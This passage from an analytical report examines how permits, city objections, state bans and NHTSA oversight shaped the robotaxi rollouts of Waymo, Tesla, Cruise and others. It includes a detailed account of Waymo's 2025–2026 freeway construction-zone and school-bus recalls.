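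As of early 2026, Tesla had few of the California permits Waymo holds. It had the DMV's permit for testing with a safety driver, but not the permits for driverless testing or deployment. It also had a charter permit from the CPUC, which covers ordinary rides with a human driver, but none of the four CPUC permits for automated vehicles. In its San Francisco Bay Area ride service, which opened in July 2025, an employee sat at the wheel and used the driver-assistance system. The CPUC considered the cars conventional vehicles. Tesla may have applied for other permits since early 2026.

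Tesla's argument resembles the one Uber lost in 2016, that a car with an attentive person at the wheel does not count as autonomous. It worked for Tesla because California excludes driver assistance from its rules for automated vehicles. A company that keeps a driver responsible can therefore offer rides in a car that does most of the driving, without going through the reviews Waymo faced.

Tesla went further in Texas, where it opened a service in Austin to invited riders in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat as a safety monitor. On January 22, 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that Tesla had begun giving rides there with no monitor in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said that a few cars without monitors would join a fleet that still mostly had them, and that their share would grow over time.

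Tesla was removing people from its cars in Texas while keeping drivers in California. This is some of the best evidence from the three cases that a permit requirement can hold a company back, because the management and the basic technology were the same in both states. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Tesla has its headquarters in Austin and might have started there anyway, and by early 2026 it had not asked California for permission to run without drivers. But a permit requirement can restrain a company that never applies, if the company expects to fail the review or doesn't want to supply the data.

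Texas did not yet require state authorization when Tesla removed its first monitors. Even so, Tesla started with a limited group of riders, kept monitors in every car for seven months, and then removed them from only a few. Waymo is therefore not the only company to expand gradually, and even one with a reputation for haste may do so without a regulator's orders. Starting small makes sense because one bad crash could end a new service.

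It is hard to tell from the monitors alone whether Waymo or Tesla was more cautious. Waymo began carrying the public in Austin with nobody in the front seats in March 2025, three months before Tesla opened there with monitors. That doesn't make Waymo more reckless, because it already had years of driverless experience. Using a monitor could mean that a company is careful or that its cars aren't ready, and the same is true of Waymo's long use of safety drivers in Phoenix.

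Waymo took about three and a half years to go from its first public riders in Phoenix to a driverless service open to everyone, while Tesla began removing monitors seven months after its first public rides. This comparison exaggerates how much more cautious Waymo was, because Tesla started eight years later and could learn from other companies' mistakes. Tesla's first rides without monitors were also closer to the few driverless rides Waymo gave early riders in 2018 and 2019 than to a service open to everyone.

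### Technology, rivals and money

These cases rule out the idea that regulation alone determined how each company rolled out its cars. Arizona's rules did not make Uber install Waymo's safeguards, and California's did not make Waymo apply when Cruise did. But the companies had more in common than the laws they operated under, and factors other than laws could also have led them to act differently. Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of management.

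Technology is one possible cause. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, Cruise started in 2013 and Uber's self-driving division started in 2015. If readiness alone determined the order, Waymo should have been the first to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Cruise was first, which suggests that it accepted a lower standard, though it may have been better prepared for that city. Nobody outside the companies has the measurements needed to tell which explanation is right.

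A company that is behind its competitors has more reason to take chances than the leader does. In late 2021, when Cruise was preparing to open in San Francisco, the consultant Grayson Brulte told Reuters, in a story that Claims Journal carried, that "Waymo is playing catch-up now". But Waymo waited another year before applying to charge for driverless rides in the city. Hang Zhao, a former Waymo scientist, said in the same story that the company took a safe approach to AI problems, especially compared with Tesla, although it needed more engineers.

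The strongest objection to Waymo's claim to have chosen caution is that Alphabet paid for the slow rollout. By the end of 2021, the project was twelve years old and had raised $5.75 billion since 2020. A company with less money might have had to open early or close. Argo AI, for example, planned to start carrying passengers in Miami with safety drivers, but it shut down in 2022 after Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it. This suggests that some cautious developers close before anyone can compare them with Waymo.

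However, the companies that took greater risks had money too. Cruise belonged to one of the world's largest carmakers. DeArman notes that investors put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving division in 2019, the year after Herzberg's death, at a valuation of more than $7 billion. Tesla could also afford to wait. Money can pay for a faster rollout as easily as a slower one, and Waymo's 2018 plan for as many as 82,000 vehicles would have been both fast and very expensive.

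The owners' reasons for investing may have mattered more than how much they invested. Driver pay was one of Uber's largest expenses, so driverless cars offered it a way to become profitable. Alphabet was already very profitable and did not need robotaxis to succeed. Waymo's board also reportedly refused to let Krafcik show off the cars in several cities, which suggests that Alphabet was more cautious than the manager it was funding.

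Alphabet's patience may have had limits. Some analysts saw the departures of Krafcik and other executives in 2021 as a sign that it was disappointed with Waymo's progress, which Waymo denied. Alphabet's funding can explain how Waymo survived such a slow rollout, but Waymo and Alphabet still chose to keep drivers in the cars and to apply later than Cruise.

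## What cities and federal regulators could stop

Cities and the federal government, like state agencies, have an interest in robotaxis. A city has to deal with a stalled car on a bus route, and the federal government is responsible for vehicle defects nationwide. San Francisco could only object when Waymo wanted to expand there, whereas New York's law forbids the service outright. NHTSA can force a company to fix its cars, but it usually acts after they have shown a fault. Of these powers, only New York's can prevent a launch, though the others might still have made Waymo more careful.

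### San Francisco's objections

California cities can't license robotaxis, because the state gave that power to the DMV and the CPUC. San Diego's transit agency therefore regulates taxis but can't regulate the robotaxis that compete with them. According to the CPUC, Waymo pointed out in 2026 that the commissioners had already declined to give cities a veto, which would have created a patchwork of local rules. In 2024, state senator Dave Cortese shelved a bill that would have given cities some control. The industry had complained that even adjacent cities might set different rules, Government Technology reported.

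San Francisco could still collect evidence and send it to the CPUC. In *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution*, Tumlin, Chang and Hillis (2023) made the case on behalf of the three local agencies they headed. The city had received 5 reports of incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars in January 2023, 10 in February, 34 in March and 30 in April. Reports about Cruise rose from 19 in January to 57 in April. One Waymo drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working, and another blocked a fire truck.

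By August, the city had counted almost 600 incidents involving the two companies, according to fire, police and transport officials. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023) said that firefighters had written about 50 reports of interference that year and that driverless cars were "not ready to scale". Mission Local (2023) put the fire department's reports at about 55. Firefighters at first filed them on a form called "Unusual Occurrence", which the department had renamed "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" by June.

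It is hard to judge from these figures how safe the cars were. In a September presentation, the county transportation authority (SFCTA 2023) estimated that Cruise had driven 3 million driverless miles in the city and Waymo 1 million. The 600 incidents therefore amount to about one per 6,700 miles. But the reports came from the public, city staff and social media, and there is no comparable count for human drivers. Reports also rose partly because the companies were driving more. On the other hand, the city thought it was seeing only a fraction of the incidents, because neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly.

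San Francisco asked the CPUC to make Waymo expand gradually, by limiting its hours, area and fleet size and relaxing those limits as the company's data improved. It did not ask the commission to refuse Waymo a permit. Tumlin and colleagues argued that the CPUC could allow less than the DMV had approved, but not more.

The CPUC declined, so Waymo probably chose to keep its waiting list after the vote, although the city's challenge to the permit gave the company a reason to avoid embarrassing incidents.

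The city asked the CPUC to suspend its decision six days after the August 2023 vote. In December it sued in a state appeals court to have the permit revoked, according to The Robot Report. The court ruled against the city on January 14, 2025, seven months after Waymo had opened the service to everyone there.

The judges would overturn the CPUC's findings only if no reasonable person could have reached them, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*. They held that the CPUC could rely on the DMV's greater expertise in road safety, and that the few, relatively minor incidents in evidence supported its finding that Waymo had a good safety record. They also rejected the city's estimate that self-driving cars crashed more often than human drivers. The city had extrapolated that estimate from limited data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo’s San Francisco Robotaxi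 Expansion Gets Court’s Safety Nod* (2025). The ruling shows that the CPUC's decision was reasonable, which is a weaker conclusion than that the cars were ready.

The objections did lead to some practical changes. By October 2023, San Francisco was electronically telling the companies where firefighters were working and how far away to keep their cars. Both companies also reported software improvements, though SFCTA (2023) said in another presentation that it was too early to know if these would help. At the time, police in California could not cite a driverless car for a moving violation. Since July 2026, a state law has let them send the manufacturer a notice instead.

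The problems continued. In comments on the December 2025 power outage, San Francisco combined Waymo's data on stopped cars with reports of three events in which automated vehicles had directly affected the fire department's response. The following month, the city's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), again raised concerns about safety and reliability in the CPUC's rulemaking.

### Where the law requires a person in the car

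Elsewhere, the law itself keeps Waymo from running driverless cars, or local politicians have tried to make it do so.

| Place | Rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York | A licensed driver must keep a hand on the wheel | The governor withdrew a proposal for service outside New York City in February |
| Washington, D.C. | Testing only, with an operator on board | A council committee rejected a bill to allow driverless service in November |
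| Massachusetts | No driverless cars | Bills to allow them were pending in October; Boston leaders had proposed a local ban |
| Seattle | Local ban proposed | City leaders were pursuing the proposal in March |
| Minneapolis | No local requirement in force | The council voted in October to require a person in the driver's seat, and the mayor vetoed it |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January to let companies apply to run driverless taxis outside New York City. She withdrew the proposal a month later because the legislature did not support it, according to WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026). Within the city, Waymo had a permit to test eight cars with human drivers until the end of March. Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) reports that a commercial service there would also need licenses from the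 city's taxi commission. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blamed opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions for the company's failure to enter the city.

Waymo wanted to launch in Washington in 2026, even though driverless cars were not yet legal there, according to FOX 5 DC's *DC bill would allow self-driving rideshare vehicles like Waymo*. Councilmember Charles Allen introduced a bill that spring to allow them, but under strict conditions. Mondaq's *Hearing On D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits And Concerns* lists a $1 million application fee, a $5 million permit fee, a limit of 200 vehicles and a ban on paid rides until 2028. The bill would also have taxed the cars 15 cents a mile.

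Allen later added to the bill a right for rideshare drivers to organize and a citywide limit of 800 vehicles across all companies. The committee still split 3–3 on November 12, which killed the bill. By then, Waymo had been testing in the city with human drivers for more than two years, according to FOX 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

When the state has not settled how to regulate robotaxis, a city may try to do so itself, as Minneapolis did. Its council voted 7–6 on October 1 to require a licensed "human monitor" in the driver's seat of every robotaxi. Waymo called this "a de facto ban on autonomous vehicles", according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to pass "human monitor" ordinance for driverless rideshares*. The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and overriding the veto would take nine votes, two more than the ordinance had received. Neighboring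 St. Paul chose to study the subject first, according to FOX 9's *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*.

### Waymo's spending as evidence

The bans in New York and Washington have delayed Waymo only if *R*, the day it would have launched without them, has already passed.

Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, found that Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, the ninth-highest total in the state. This is slight evidence that Waymo expected New York law to restrict it, since it would probably not have paid to remove a law otherwise.

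However, lobbying shows that Waymo expects to want permission, not that it is ready to use it. The company has lobbied in New York since at least 2019, when most of its rides in Phoenix still had a person at the wheel, so New York's law can't have been what kept driverless Waymos out of Manhattan that year. Changing a law can take years, and $1.1 million is a small commitment for a company that Alphabet funds, so it makes sense to start lobbying years before the cars are ready.

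Waymo's investment in Washington is stronger evidence. WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026) reports that Matt Walsh, a Waymo policy executive, told the council in July that the company had recently committed "tens of millions of dollars" to service centers and charging sites there. Those sites would be far too expensive for a few test cars. By then, Waymo had driven more than 300,000 miles in the city with human drivers, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.

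Waymo was starting service in new cities about ten months after announcing them, so Washington's law has probably begun to delay its launch there. The length of the delay is unclear, partly because the law also forbids driverless testing. Waymo therefore can't complete the last stage of its usual preparation, and even its engineers may not know when the cars would have been ready.

New York is a less certain case. Waymo started with only eight test cars in a very large city, and it would also need to handle snow. Even if the legislature had changed the law in 2026, the company would probably have spent many more months testing before carrying passengers without a driver.

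Waymo was not especially cautious about seeking permission to operate without drivers in these places, though it could still be careful about when it removed them. Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* quotes the consultant Grayson Brulte saying that the company was "going into markets where the policy is not ready yet". Waymo had also replaced its head of public policy with Justin Kintz, who led Uber's policy team when many cities did not want Uber.

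### Jobs as well as safety

Many opponents want to keep these laws to protect jobs, a concern that has little to do with how well the cars drive. Jaime Contreras, a leader of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU, told WTOP News that Waymo was "a job killer". Washington has about 35,000 gig workers, and some of the drivers who testified relied on the work as a second or third job. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, opposed even a service limited to the parts of the state outside New York City because it thought job losses there would spread to the city.

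After meeting labor leaders, including some from a union representing 70,000 app drivers, the Massachusetts governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless taxis, according to a Boston Globe report cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*. The public seems to share the drivers' concern. In University of California San Diego research cited by Axios, people worried more about job losses than about safety, and 85 percent thought driverless cars would put rideshare and delivery drivers out of work.

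Opponents also have safety concerns. In *Rideshare union speaks out against autonomous vehicles in Cambridge* (2026), Boston 25 News reported that union members in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described Waymos driving through crime scenes and impeding fire trucks, and that a councilor said the city's seventeenth-century street layout was already dangerous enough. In Washington, the councilmembers who voted no mentioned motorcades, protests and pedestrians, and one of them, Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George, said the city could not be a "guinea pig".

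Waymo can, in principle, answer the safety concerns with evidence. Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, an opinion piece that favors the cars, cites Insurance Institute for Highway Safety research in which Waymo's vehicles had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But a better crash record doesn't help a driver who loses her income, and might make her lose it sooner. Councilmember Zachary Parker said he supported bringing the cars to the city but voted against the Washington bill, citing their effect on existing jobs as one of his concerns.

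Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim for an elected council, and people who can't drive have an equally legitimate interest in the service, which is why disability advocates testified for the Washington bill. But when a law keeps Waymo out mainly to protect drivers' jobs, the delay is little evidence of whether the company needed restraining, because a careful company would have to wait too.

### What the federal government approves

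NHTSA sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The agency does not approve a model before it goes on sale, and its standards do not cover whether software can drive. Waymo therefore needed no federal approval to remove its safety drivers or enter a new city.

Waymo avoided another federal requirement through its choice of vehicles. The Chrysler minivans and Jaguars it converted were ordinary production cars that already met federal safety standards. Waymo added sensors and computers but left the steering wheel and pedals in place.

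Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, designed a vehicle without manual controls. Some federal standards assume that a driver will use such controls, so Zoox needed an exemption from those standards. It gave free rides in Las Vegas from September 2025 under an exemption for demonstrations. In August 2026 it started charging, after NHTSA granted it a commercial exemption, the Los Angeles Times reported. The federal requirement probably delayed Zoox's paid service, since the company was already carrying passengers and began charging soon after it got permission.

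An exemption request also lets NHTSA ask questions before a launch. When Cruise sought an exemption for the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi, the agency asked how quickly the company responded to incidents. San Francisco officials showed the CPUC the public version of Cruise's answers, which had the relevant parts blacked out.

Federal rules may have influenced Waymo's choice of vehicle, since its 2015 prototype had no steering wheel or pedals. But a converted car had other advantages for a company still testing, most obviously that a safety driver could take over.

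### Whether the threat of later action made Waymo careful

NHTSA has more power once the cars are on the road. Since June 2021, its standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. During a defect investigation, the agency can demand information, and it can order a recall if the company does not issue one. A software recall often means an update, and the cars may keep running in the meantime.

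The threat of such action could make a company wait, depending on how much it stands to lose. Suppose launching early would earn a company *B*, but adds a chance *q* of a serious failure, after which a regulator's response would cost it *C*. If money is all that matters, the company should launch early only if

*B* > *qC*

If *B* is $10 million and *q* is 2 percent, a regulator that would only require a $5 million software fix creates an expected cost of $100,000, so the company launches. If the regulator would shut down a business worth $1 billion, the expected cost is $20 million, and the company waits. A state that can suspend the whole service is therefore a stronger deterrent than a federal agency whose usual remedy is a recall. The deterrent also grows with the company, because a failure in one city can put the service in all the others at risk.

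Federal investigations do not seem to have slowed Waymo much. In May 2024, NHTSA opened one into 17 crashes and five possible traffic violations. TechSpot says the incidents included hitting parked cars. Over the next 13 months, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco and Los Angeles and launched in Austin and Atlanta. It may still have been more careful in ways outsiders could not see.

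The reporting order can't explain Waymo's slow start in Phoenix either, because NHTSA issued it eight months after the driverless service opened to the public there. NHTSA could order recalls long before then, but Uber and Cruise faced that threat too, and it did not make Uber set up a safety department or Cruise's managers ground their fleet. If the threat of federal action made Waymo more careful, it must have mattered more to Waymo than to its rivals, perhaps because Alphabet had a valuable reputation to protect.

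### Proposals to change the federal system

By early 2026, Congress was moving to override state rules for self-driving cars with national ones, according to a headline in Fox News' *New York halts robotaxi expansion plan*. One House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case and would raise the number of exempt vehicles each manufacturer may put on the road from 2,500 a year to 90,000. In July, Mondaq still described a federal framework as "potential".

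In September 2025, NHTSA announced a narrower plan to rewrite several standards that assume a human driver, including those on gear controls, windshield wipers and lights. If it does, companies such as Zoox would have less need for exemptions.

Neither the higher limit nor the new standards would help Waymo much while it uses cars with manual controls. National rules that override state law could matter far more, but only if they cover laws like New York's. A rule that only stopped states from setting their own standards for driving software might leave in place a requirement that somebody sit at the wheel. The safety case would be less of a burden for Waymo than for most companies, because Waymo already prepares one.

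## Freeways and school buses, 2025 to 2026

Between the fall of 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into freeway construction zones, each time running software Waymo had approved. These failures are a good test of whether the company restrains itself, because its recall filings show when it made its internal decisions, and outsiders can compare those dates with regulators' actions.

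### Permission and launch

California allowed Waymo onto freeways long before the company offered rides on them. The CPUC's approval of March 1, 2024, covered highways in parts of Los Angeles and the Bay Area at up to 65 miles an hour, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*. Waymo said at the time that it had "no immediate plans" to use them. Almost 11 months later, it announced driverless freeway trips in Los Angeles for its employees only, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is getting ready to tackle Los Angeles' freeways* (2025). CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways* reported that Waymo opened freeway rides to selected members of the public on November 12, 2025.

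Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public about 20 months after California cleared it to, so the permits did not cause that wait. It began offering them in Phoenix the same day, although Arizona required no comparable approval.

At a press event before the launch, covered by Baron in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo software engineering director Pierre Kreitmann noted that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. A year later, Waymo's cars mishandled construction and police activity. So the company had foreseen the general problem, and either thought it had solved it or accepted the remaining risk.

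### Construction zones in the spring

The first failure was in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, when a Waymo drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and entered a planned construction zone. It happened five more times on April 19. Waymo described these events in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's Field Safety Committee, an internal group that reviews problems in service, began meeting about them on April 20. The committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them.

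Those measures did not prevent a larger failure in the Bay Area. On May 18, seven Waymos drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to the filing, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. That month, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding through San Francisco when their Waymo entered a construction zone. He told CBS News that he remembered signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

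The committee restricted freeway driving again on May 19, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board, which makes the final decision on releases, reviewed the problem on June 1 and asked for more information. On June 8 it decided to recall every Waymo able to drive on freeways without a human driver. The filing puts the number at 3,871, while news reports ranged from 3,800 to nearly 4,000.

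### Whether the May pause was voluntary

Waymo told TechCrunch that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations" and had notified state and federal regulators, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The recall filing supports this. It attributes the restrictions, which came one day after the Bay Area incidents, to Waymo's own committee and mentions no agency order.

The DMV's later account makes this less certain. CBS News reported that the DMV said in November that Waymo's latest incidents had come despite a "prior restriction" and after corrective action for the ones in May. Scripps News also reported that, according to the DMV, a previous restriction had followed the May incidents. Neither report makes clear whether the DMV meant an order of its own or Waymo's pause.

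The DMV could have ordered a pause itself. On April 28, three weeks before Waymo's pause, it adopted rules that let it place targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Until then, its best-known action against a robotaxi company was suspending Cruise's driverless permits. An agency is more likely to restrict one kind of driving than to shut down a whole business, so Waymo had reason to expect an order if it did nothing.

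But a California order could explain only part of the pause, because Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix and Miami. The company very probably decided to pause on its own, and may have done so sooner because the DMV could act.

### What supported resuming

Waymo also decided when the problem counted as fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo amended on July 2, lists the dates. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and finished updating the fleet on June 29. It had been off the freeways for 37 days.

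The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, prioritize them over other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved the car's response to emergency vehicles in those zones. Waymo changed its operations too, so it could identify planned roadworks in advance and remote staff could give more help to a car that had entered them.

Waymo reopened freeway rides to the public later, on July 29 in Phoenix, with other cities to follow, and people had to join an "interest list" in the app, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). The company therefore had almost five weeks of renewed freeway driving to find problems before carrying the public on freeways.

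In other respects the return was less gradual. Waymo told TechCrunch that it would resume across its whole service area, "including areas with construction", Gizmodo reported. It could have reopened freeways but kept its cars off any route with roadworks at first. That would have made trips longer and cancelled some routes, but it would also have limited the harm if the new software didn't work.

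Outsiders had little evidence to judge the decision. Waymo said it had used software upgrades, simulation and testing to improve its cars' response to construction zones, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The amended filing explains what engineers changed but gives no test results, such as how many closures the new software faced, how many of them were on real roads, or how often the cars still got them wrong. It also does not mention any agency checking the fix before Waymo resumed.

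### The failures of fall 2026

Waymo's cars were soon entering closed lanes again. In the company's next recall filing, Rivers found eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6. They probably include the best-known one, on November 5, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so workers could clear debris. A driverless Waymo tried to get past them and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Several officers had to block it with their cars, according to Freedom Bunker, and a video of the encounter drew more than 3.3 million views.

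Waymo responded that day by changing the conditions in which its cars could operate, to make them less likely to meet closed freeway lanes, according to an account of the recall filing in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On November 9, three more Waymos entered freeway work areas that crews had marked with cones. The company added more restrictions on November 10 and 11.

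On November 11, the DMV restricted Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, barring its cars from California freeways without a human driver. A spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, said the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. The restriction has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

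The order became public only on November 17, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). A Waymo spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere on November 11 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo announced the stop in its other markets only on November 17, so service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin seemed to have continued for six days after the ban. The recall filing supports the spokesperson's account, because it shows that all 4,488 affected vehicles had received the interim remedy by November 11. Rivers describes that remedy as removing the vehicles' ability to use freeways. Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

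It is less clear whether Waymo would have stopped freeway rides nationwide without the DMV's order. It was already tightening its restrictions on November 10, so it may have been moving toward a complete halt. But its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, described the order and then said that Waymo had "also" restricted freeway driving elsewhere, in line with its "safety-first principles".

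Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. The second recall followed a collision in May. A Waymo had correctly stopped for an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, it drove off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating the software for this problem on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company had no permanent fix for the freeway problem as of November 30, so freeway rides remained suspended.

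### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars usually stopped, but in the fall of 2025 some started moving again too early.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly classify a Waymo waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on to clear the road. As in the construction zones, the software had put a reasonable goal ahead of a more important one.

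The change also passed Waymo's internal review, which covers compliance with traffic law before a release. Waymo deployed the software widely in mid-September. Its own monitoring found the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus, then drove past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. That month, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and traced the cause. On October 30, the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release.

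Around this time, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called a September incident that had prompted the federal investigation an "edge case", according to Baron. Kyle Vogt reportedly used the same term for the Cruise crash of 2023. The term fit the Waymo incident poorly, because a software change had introduced the fault and it kept recurring.

Austin's school district documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the Austin district's letter to Waymo, which says that in one case a Waymo drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Waymo had already assured the district that software updates were in place. The district replied that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required".

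The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving when buses usually pick up and drop off students. On November 24, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to Waymo's recall filing of December 10, the fix had gone to all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and the company's Safety Board had decided on a recall on December 2. The filing mentions no halt at school times and describes a software-only remedy, which suggests that Waymo relied on the update instead.

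Texas did not let local governments regulate robotaxis, so the school district could only ask Waymo to pause service for a few hours on school days. This was the kind of small restriction that Waymo's Safety Board can impose when evidence is incomplete, and it would have protected children while Waymo checked whether the fix worked. But riders would have lost the service at some of the busiest times of day, and many would have traveled with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. The Board looked at how often human drivers do so before it decided on the recall. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that Waymo also said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

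Austin officials said at least five violations came after the update that Waymo believed had fixed the problem. Those cases were inconclusive, because Waymo sent the update out over 12 days and some of the cars might not yet have had it. Later incidents were harder to attribute to a delayed update. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo said every car had the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

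Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. If so, the problem may have become much rarer by the time NHTSA opened the query. But the reply also implies that citations continued for about four months after the fix, and the period without them includes the summer, when few school buses run. Some violations also go uncited, including Waymo's first known case, in September 2025.

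### Who acted first

The table compares how long Waymo took to respond to each problem after the first known incident.

| Problem | First known incident | Waymo's first restriction or fix | Days | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| School buses | Sept. 22, 2025 | Decision on Oct. 30 to send out a software fix | 38 | NHTSA opened an investigation in October |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | April 11, 2026 | Freeway restrictions, after meetings that began April 20 | At least 9 | None mentioned in Waymo's filing |
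| Lane closures in the Bay Area | May 18, 2026 | Freeway restrictions on May 19 | 1 | The DMV had recently gained the power to restrict the cars |
| Closed lanes in the fall | Oct. 1, 2026, or later | Narrower operating conditions on Nov. 6 | Up to 36 | Highway Patrol officers blocked a car the same day |

Waymo responded fastest in May, when seven cars failed on one day. It took much longer when incidents came one or a few at a time. This is partly understandable, because engineers need several cases to tell a pattern from an isolated mistake. The delay in the fall of 2026 is harder to excuse, because Waymo had recalled its cars for entering freeway construction zones by then, and even one or two new entries should have suggested that the fix was inadequate.

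The freeway record partly supports Waymo's claim to be cautious. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May before any agency is known to have told it to. In November it also stopped them in Arizona, Florida and Texas, where California's order did not apply.

But stopping in the other states was also in Waymo's interest. If one of its cars had killed a construction worker in Phoenix the week after California called the same driving an imminent hazard, Waymo would have struggled to defend itself in court or keep its permission to operate. Once the DMV had acted, a company worried only about lawsuits would probably have made the same decision as a cautious one.

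Waymo's earlier decisions to keep driving count against it more heavily. It approved freeway rides in 2025, and its cars entered construction zones in April and May. It approved a return to freeways in June, and its cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. On November 6 it chose a partial restriction over a complete halt, and three more cars entered closed lanes three days later. Each decision may have been reasonable given the evidence Waymo had, but together they show that it repeatedly overestimated how well its cars could handle closed freeway lanes.

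The DMV's order therefore matters mainly because it changes who decides when freeway rides resume. In June, Waymo judged its own fix and resumed the rides after 37 days. Now, at least in California, it must first persuade the DMV that the rides should resume.

The order may not have reduced Waymo's freeway service yet. At the end of November, the company still had no permanent fix and was not offering freeway rides even in states that allowed them. If it returns to freeways in Phoenix while still waiting for the DMV, the remaining wait will roughly measure the delay the order causes. That measure could understate the delay if Waymo holds off in Phoenix to avoid annoying the DMV.

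### How a safer driver can be an imminent hazard

While the DMV was calling Waymo's freeway driving dangerous, the company claimed that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had in comparable conditions, based on more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It also claims 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 93 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports these figures alongside the DMV's order.

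The figures are Waymo's own, but other evidence is consistent with them. According to the Arizona Daily Star, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate in Phoenix was 76 percent lower than human drivers'. Its researchers warned that differences in how people and companies report crashes make the comparison difficult. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

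Waymo's claims and the DMV's finding can both be true, partly because a car can do something very dangerous without crashing. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026, so none of them would raise its crash rate. Driving past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not raise it either. By the time of the June recall, federal data on Waymo incidents near Phoenix's freeways included none in construction zones, although Waymo reported six there in April.

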